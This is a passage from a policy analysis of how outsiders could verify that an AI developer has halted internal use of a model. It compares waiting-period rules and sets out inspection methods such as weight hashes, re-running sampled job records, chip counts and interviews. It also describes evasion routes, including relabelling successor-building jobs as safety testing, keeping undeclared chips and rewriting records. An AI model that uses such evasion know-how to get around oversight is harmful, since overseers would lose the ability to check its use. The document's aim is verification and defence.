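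That share would be at least ten times the one estimated earlier for OpenAI's researchers. Under the earlier assumptions of idle chips and a 10% error, energy data that matched a full halt would raise the probability of a full halt from 50% to about 75%. But the letter's figures are estimates, and "use" may not be proportional to the number of chips.

Companies also have strong reasons to keep releasing models. Anthropic needs customers to help pay for its computing commitments. Jackson reports that some of OpenAI's users threatened to switch to Anthropic when GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear. The gap is therefore more likely to grow at a company that has a large lead or plenty of cash than at one whose customers can easily leave.

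### What an outsider could check

The table shows how the three rules apply to a developer's own staff, assuming the proposed law sets a 90-day wait that starts when training ends.

| What staff use the new model for | Anthropic's 14-day pledge | Amodei's proposed law | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business strategy or safety research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Building a successor, 20 days after training | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
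| Building a successor, 100 days after training, with no public release | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Building a successor after 90 days on sale, followed by a public halt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

None of the rules would require a full halt. An outsider who proved that staff were using a model during the wait would also have to prove that they were using it to build a stronger one. Under the rule in the last row, a company could sell a model for 90 days, withdraw it and keep using it for research. Patel could close that gap by requiring the company to keep the model on sale for as long as the company used it for research.

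Under Patel's rule, a public halt during the 90 days could extend the wait, depending on how the interruption was counted. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, became unavailable three days later and returned on 1 July. The wait would have ended on 7 September if the interruption were ignored, on about 26 September if only days of public access counted, and on 29 September if the count restarted when the model returned. A government order to withdraw a model could therefore delay a company's research as well as its sales, which would give the company another reason to contest the order and the government another reason to issue it.

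The main advantage of Patel's rule for outsiders is that it uses the release date. Anyone can look up when a model went on sale and add 90 days. Only the company knows when it finished training a model or when staff first used it, and the finish date is debatable because developers often keep training a model for months after pretraining.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company finishes training Model A on 1 March 2027. Nine days later, it puts its agents to work on the training code for a successor, Model B, and records the job as safety testing.

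| Date in 2027 | Event | Can the public see it? | Amodei's proposed law | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training of Model A ends | No | Wait begins | Wait has not begun |
| 10 March | Model A starts work on Model B | No | Breach | Breach |
| 30 May | Ninety days since training ended | No | Wait ends | Wait has not begun |
| 1 June | Model A goes on sale | Yes | No further limit | Wait begins |
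| 30 August | Ninety days since release | Yes, from the release date | No further limit | Wait ends |
| 15 December | Model B goes on sale | Yes | No further limit | No further limit |

An honest company could have released both models on those dates, though Model B's release might be slightly suspicious if it came sooner than expected. Suppose that an honest company had a 30% chance of finishing Model B by 15 December and a cheating one had a 45% chance. Someone who initially saw a 50% probability that the company had obeyed the rule would then lower it to 40%, which is not enough to bring a case.

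Suppose a leaked message from an engineer, dated 20 May, mentions that Model A is rewriting the training code. Under Patel's rule, this would be good evidence of a breach, since Model A was not yet on sale. Under Amodei's proposal, the company could reply that it had finished training Model A before 19 February, so the 90 days were over. An outsider could not disprove this without the company's records.

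Patel's rule has its own loophole. Because the public version may have extra safeguards, customers expect it to behave differently from the internal one. A company could sell a weaker version as Model A, keep the stronger one for its researchers, and blame the difference on the safeguards.

To detect these violations, an investigator would need at least four kinds of record:

- dated fingerprints of each saved version of the weights, to establish when training ended
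- job logs that identify the version of the model, who started the job and what it did
- the history of Model B's training code and data, including which parts Model A produced
- evidence that the weights serving customers are the same as those the researchers use

The purpose of a job would often remain debatable. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 for software migrations before its release. A migration can pass for ordinary maintenance even if it moves a training program to a faster language, which could let the company train its next model sooner. Safety work raises a similar problem, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. A company could describe such work as maintenance or safety research without falsifying its logs.

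Voluntary reports are no substitute for these records. Anthropic's own risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He wants the law to place outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like employees have. The evaluators could read the job logs themselves, but in the invented case they would also have to open a job labelled as safety testing and recognise that it was helping to build Model B.

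## Inspecting an organisation that says it has stopped

A full halt is simpler to check than a waiting period because any use of the model violates the halt. An inspector only has to find out whether the model has run since the halt began.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 AI chips at five sites announces a full halt of one model on 1 March 2027. It keeps training and selling other models, and lets inspectors in on 1 April. Nobody seems to have published a procedure for this exact inspection, but two works cover most of the steps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues discusses rules for training and running models in more technical detail.

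Scher's catalogue needs some adapting for a full halt, in which developers must also stop running existing models. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would require developers to stop frontier research but let them keep running the models they already had.

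### Which weights have to stop

Inspectors can identify the weights they are looking for by a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, even if someone renames it, but changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. If every job's record includes the hash of the weights it used, inspectors can easily recognise a renamed copy.

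This test misses a slightly retrained copy because the copy's weights have changed. Harack and colleagues note that small changes to a model take relatively little computing, which makes fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once copies have spread widely. The agreement should therefore cover every version whose training started from the halted weights or from one of their descendants.

The developer would have to supply a record of which models descend from the halted one, and it might leave out a descendant by presenting it as a new model. Harack and colleagues describe a check for this, which relies on the fact that training normally starts from random numbers. The developer of a supposedly new model declares the source of those numbers in advance, and inspectors later compare the numbers with a saved copy of the model's initial weights. A descendant of the halted model would fail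 this check because its training started from already trained weights.

A model trained on the halted model's answers shares none of its weights, so a family tree based on weights would not include it. The agreement has to specify whether the halt covers such a model. Training on answers generated before the halt is arguably not a use of the halted model, but generating new answers for that training after the halt clearly is.

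Scher also considers restricting which models chips can run, using a list of either banned or permitted models. A list of banned models would miss a retrained copy that nobody had reported. A list of permitted models would block it, but the developer is still training other models, and inspectors would have to approve each new version before staff could run it. The technology isn't ready either. Scher's closest precedent is digital rights management, software meant to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor track record.

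The developer may want an exception for safety tests, like the replays OpenAI ran before it restored staff access to its model. It could register each test beforehand, as Scher proposes for research that stays legal under a ban. Any unregistered run would then break the agreement, whatever its purpose.

### Counting the chips and stopping the jobs

The developer next lists its sites, its chips and any computing capacity it rents. Inspectors count the chips and compare the totals with sales records and cloud providers' bills. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction to check that nobody has assembled large numbers of them into an undeclared cluster.

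Counting chips takes a lot of people. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could examine a data centre thoroughly once, return when the operator replaces equipment, and make occasional surprise visits, but could not keep re-examining every chip. Between visits, the inspectors would rely on seals, cameras and other sensors that detect tampering without revealing what the chips compute.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the jobs have ended. The paper *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a program started by an AI agent may keep running after the agent is stopped. It recommends that an independent verifier look for running processes and pending tasks, and confirm that the operator has revoked access permissions. In this case, inspectors would search for jobs that call the halted model, scheduled jobs that would load it next Sunday, and accounts that can still read its weights. This search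 might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked for six days in July. The check goes out of date, so the paper calls for a new one whenever the relevant settings change.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the cruder method of cutting power to the hardware. Inspectors could check a data centre's power draw to confirm that the whole site is off, or use cameras and visits to confirm that particular servers are off. This would be very good evidence that those machines are off, but weak evidence that the model is no longer in use, because the developer could load the weights onto any of its other chips.

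Unplugging would work better if the developer first gathered every copy of the weights onto a few servers, which the inspectors could then seal. But Harack and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a piece of data. The inspectors would know that the sealed copies were idle, but they would still have to check whether other chips were running another copy.

### Re-running a random sample

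The developer's other models also keep its chips busy, so chip activity alone doesn't show whether the halted system is still running. Inspectors need a record of every job that includes when it ran, on which chips, with which weights, who started it, and its inputs and outputs. Scher considers providing records on request easier to introduce than full-time auditors, and probably more acceptable to companies, but weaker as evidence.

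The developer could rewrite awkward records before handing them over. It can guard against this by publishing a hash of each day's records at the end of the day. The hash reveals nothing about their contents, but any later change to the records would produce a different hash. An honest developer could start on the first day of the halt, a month before any inspector arrived. Harack and colleagues add that inspectors should choose which records to test only after the developer has committed to all of them.

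A test could go like this:

1. Inspectors pick a record at random, such as a job on 9 March that the developer attributes to an older, permitted model.
2. The developer supplies the input, the settings and the older model's weights, and the inspectors check them against the published hash.
3. Inspectors run the job again on chips they trust.
4. They compare the new output with the recorded one. If the halted model really did the work, the two should differ.

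Chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors have to allow for small discrepancies. Harack and colleagues think exact repetition should be possible with effort.

If a share *f* of the records is false, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independent checks find at least one false record is therefore:

*1 − (1 − f)^n*

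With *f* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 95%. The table shows how quickly the task grows as cheating becomes rarer.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false record. If a re-run exposed a false record only half the time, the 95% in the second row would fall to 78%.

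If continued use would have made 1% of the records false, and 300 checks find no false records, the likelihood ratio for a full halt is about 20, raising the probability of a full halt from 50% to 95%. If continued use would have made only 0.1% of the records false, the same result would raise the probability from 50% to 57%.

Inspectors can do better by concentrating their checks where internal use is likely. Suppose 0.1% of all records are false, and all of them come from research clusters that produce 5% of the records. Then 2% of the records from those clusters are false, and 300 checks there would almost certainly find at least one false record.

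A dishonest developer could defeat the re-run by giving the same prompt to the older model afterwards and recording that model's answer instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests catching this with devices that both sides have examined. The devices would log a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors would compare the log with the developer's records. This could also reveal jobs that the developer had left out of its records. But nobody would have installed the devices before the inspectors came, so the evidence for March would always be weaker than the evidence for April onwards.

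The inspectors' sample cannot include work done on chips missing from the list, however many records they test. If staff run the halted model on 200 undeclared chips, every record from the declared chips may still be true.

### Why a training run is easier to check

Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but internal use can take far less computing. Harack and colleagues mention a rack-sized machine that holds 72 AI chips, and suppose that one is enough to run the halted model for a small team. It would account for 0.07% of the developer's chips. If inspectors tested 300 randomly chosen hours of chip time, they would have about a 19% chance of sampling that machine, but would be virtually certain to sample a secret training run on 10,000 chips.

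Staff could also spread the work over several sites, since copies of a model can answer different requests without communicating. Scher concludes that monitoring what models are asked to do would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

An organisation can also hide its use of the halted model among its use of permitted models. Software can sometimes distinguish training from inference by measuring a chip's power draw and memory use, but the halted model and a permitted model of similar size would probably produce much the same measurements. According to Harack and colleagues, use is also harder to regulate than training because checking it usually requires access to much more private information.

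The sources propose a remedy for each of these difficulties, but few of the remedies are ready.

| Difficulty | Proposed remedy | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rename the model | Record the hash of the weights for every job | Computing a hash is routine; proving which weights a chip loaded is harder |
| Staff retrain it slightly | Allow only approved models on the chips | Needs substantial research |
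| A few chips are enough | Monitor nearly every cluster and re-run samples | One to three years of intense work, by the Oxford report's estimate |
| Permitted jobs surround it | Scan code, prompts and answers automatically | Companies already scan for misuse; proving to outsiders that a scan covers everything is difficult |
| The records omit some jobs | Log network traffic with trusted devices | Perhaps several months to build; untested at scale |

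### Asking the staff

Interviews need no new technology, and they have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a facility's personnel. They work only if inspectors reach someone who knows about the continued use and is willing to talk.

Suppose 20 of a developer's 2,000 employees know that it still uses the system, and 5 of them would admit it. If inspectors interviewed 100 employees at random, they would have about a 64% chance of meeting someone who knew, but only a 23% chance of meeting someone who would tell them. Harack and colleagues point out that an organisation can lower these chances by keeping such employees away from inspectors or by telling only loyal staff. They expect interviews to be useful when the stakes are low and much less useful when a state's security is involved.

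Inspectors could improve their chances of detecting continued use by interviewing the engineers who schedule jobs on the chips. They could ask questions whose answers can be checked against the records, such as "Which model did you use on 9 March?", rather than general ones such as "Has the company complied?"

Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is going on. This takes little effort, but Scher doubts that it would work against a highly competent adversary. It might still help an honest developer find something it had overlooked, because the signers would each have to ask their own teams first.

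### Looking for sites that are not on the list

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), how hard they are to find depends mostly on their size. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that.

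The cooling equipment for a site with 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and hotels use, and a 100-chip site fits entirely inside a 12-metre container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if somebody tried to hide it.

Sales records help limit how large a hidden site could be, but they can't rule out one big enough for a small team, which needs only a few dozen chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million.

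*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only under demanding conditions, and that satellites would be more likely to spot the construction than the finished site. Data centres in old mines would be easier to maintain than underwater ones. But this research mainly concerns secret training, and someone who only wanted to keep using a halted model could put a rack of servers in an ordinary office building.

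Inspectors need the right to enter a suspected building quickly. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors may visit any facility in any member state at short notice, and the state may not refuse. Nobody has ever used this right. It might also work less well for AI, because staff can stop a job before the inspectors reach the machines. The inspectors would have to secure the machines and their logs first.

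Scher expects insiders and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding a secret site. A company would probably find such a site harder to hide than a state would, because it has to buy or rent the chips from a supplier, pay for the electricity and explain both expenses to its accountants.

### A halt that a treaty failed to secure

The Soviet Union promised to give up biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly ran a biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) calls the programme the most significant breach of the convention and notes that some of the agents were ready for use on intercontinental missiles. Other countries learned of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

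The programme was large, yet it took 16 years for a defector to expose it. A handful of researchers using a halted model would include far fewer potential defectors. But an engineer who leaves an AI company does not have to flee the country, and usually has other employers to choose from.

The convention had no formal system of inspections, so Biopreparat is evidence of how little a signed promise is worth without one, not evidence that inspections fail. A weapons programme needs laboratories, production equipment and stocks of dangerous organisms, which take time to remove, whereas a company can stop a model in seconds and start it again after the inspectors leave. A single visit that found nothing would therefore be worth much less than continuous monitoring.

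The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, partly because of commercial secrecy. Harack and colleagues explain that offensive and defensive biology are hard to tell apart, so effective inspections would have meant collecting information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets. An AI developer could object to inspections on similar grounds.

### What a company would have to reveal

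Letting inspectors walk around a data centre reveals little sensitive information, because they see only the layout, the equipment and the cables. The records are far more sensitive. They contain customers' conversations with the permitted models, and the programs behind them may contain the company's most valuable discoveries. Companies also worry about informal disclosure. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that staff would release trade secrets under the guise of reporting danger.

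Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would inspect and monitor. The company would send encrypted records there, the re-runs would take place inside, and only the results would come out. If 300 jobs passed, the inspectors would learn only that. Afterwards the centre would delete the data in a way that both sides could confirm.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from Scher's institute, describes an alternative in which confidential data never leaves the company's building, even when encrypted. Monitoring equipment would fit onto existing chips and could in principle consist of off-the-shelf parts. In exchange, the company would have to accept guards, access controls and inspections of the wiring. A company's choice between this and the neutral site might depend on whether it worried more about theft in transit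 or about having guards on its premises.

The company and the inspectors also both have to trust the testing software. The company wants to read it to check that it doesn't copy secrets, but a company that knows the whole test can prepare for it. This is a serious problem when inspectors are measuring whether a model is dangerous. It matters less when they are checking a halt, because the re-run can be completely public as long as the company doesn't know which records the inspectors will choose.

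### What a defence ministry would have to reveal

A ministry has more to hide, including where its chips are. If it depends on them in wartime, an enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets. It may also refuse to let foreigners question its analysts. Inspecting the developer would not cover the ministry's own copies of the system. For example, inspectors who had examined every chip at Anthropic could not have certified that the US military had stopped using Claude.

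Harack and colleagues suggest several remedies, each of which would leave a gap for a halted model:

- **Containers.** Inspectors check a small data centre inside a shipping container and fit it with monitors, and then the ministry moves it to a secret place. The monitors themselves could give the place away. If one recorded the exact time of a loud noise, for example, an enemy could use this to help work out where it was. The authors say that the idea needs much more study.
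- **Sealed declarations.** The ministry commits to a list of its sites by publishing a hash, and reveals parts of the list later or when challenged. This protects the locations for a while, but a false list might go undetected for just as long.
- **Exemptions.** The ministry may keep a limited number of sites or jobs out of the inspection at first, and the limit tightens over time.
- **Separation.** The ministry keeps AI chips away from secret weapons, so that inspectors can visit the one without seeing the other. This is cheap for new buildings and expensive for existing ones.

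Exemptions are reasonable in an agreement about large training runs, because a small exempt site could contribute little to one. They would hardly work in a full halt, because a ministry that exempted 1% of its 100,000 chips could run the halted model on those 1,000 chips, which could be enough for many of its analysts.

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year. Until someone does this, inspectors at a ministry would have to rely on visits, interviews and whatever records the ministry chose to show them.
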